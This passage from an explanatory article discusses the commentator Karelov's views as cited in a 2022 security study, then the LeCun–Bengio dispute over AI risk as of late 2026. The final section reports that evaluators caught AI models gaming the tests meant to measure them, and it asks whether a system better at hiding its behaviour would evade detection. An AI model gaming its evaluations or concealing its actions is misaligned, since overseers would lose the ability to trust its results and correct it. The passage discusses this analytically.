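At least one scholarly article cites Karelov, though on a different subject. Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh (2022), in *Cognitive Dimension of Security*, refer to his 28 June 2021 post on the Russian blogging platform Yandex Zen about big changes in societies, states and individuals. They credit him with the view that in the online world, which grew during the pandemic, social status comes from likes and followers instead of money and power. The blog's name, "the world is not easy", matches the Telegram handle @theworldisnoteasy, which makes it more likely that the handle is his.

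So Karelov was writing about technology's effects on society more than a year before ChatGPT. But that passage is weak evidence that he was a pessimist who later sided with Hinton. Its gloom may come entirely from Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh, who are deeply gloomy about social networks and compare them to drugs, and a remark about likes is a poor guide to anyone's opinion of superintelligence. It is not known which side Karelov leaned toward, how he treated LeCun and Ng, or whether he changed his mind between 2022 and 2024.

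### The dispute in late 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company building AI with a different design, meant to learn how the physical world works, so he still doubted language models at that point. Since then, AI systems have proved several mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades or longer, and evaluators have caught AI models gaming the tests meant to measure them. The proofs are very hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't reason, although these systems have had a great deal of training beyond predicting text, and LeCun could say that they are no longer what he was criticizing. It is harder to judge which side the gaming supports. It is nothing like a desire for power but quite like the cheating for reward that Bengio described. However, people noticed it and can tighten their tests, as LeCun would have predicted. He and Bengio can still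 disagree about whether that will be true of a system that is better at hiding what it does.
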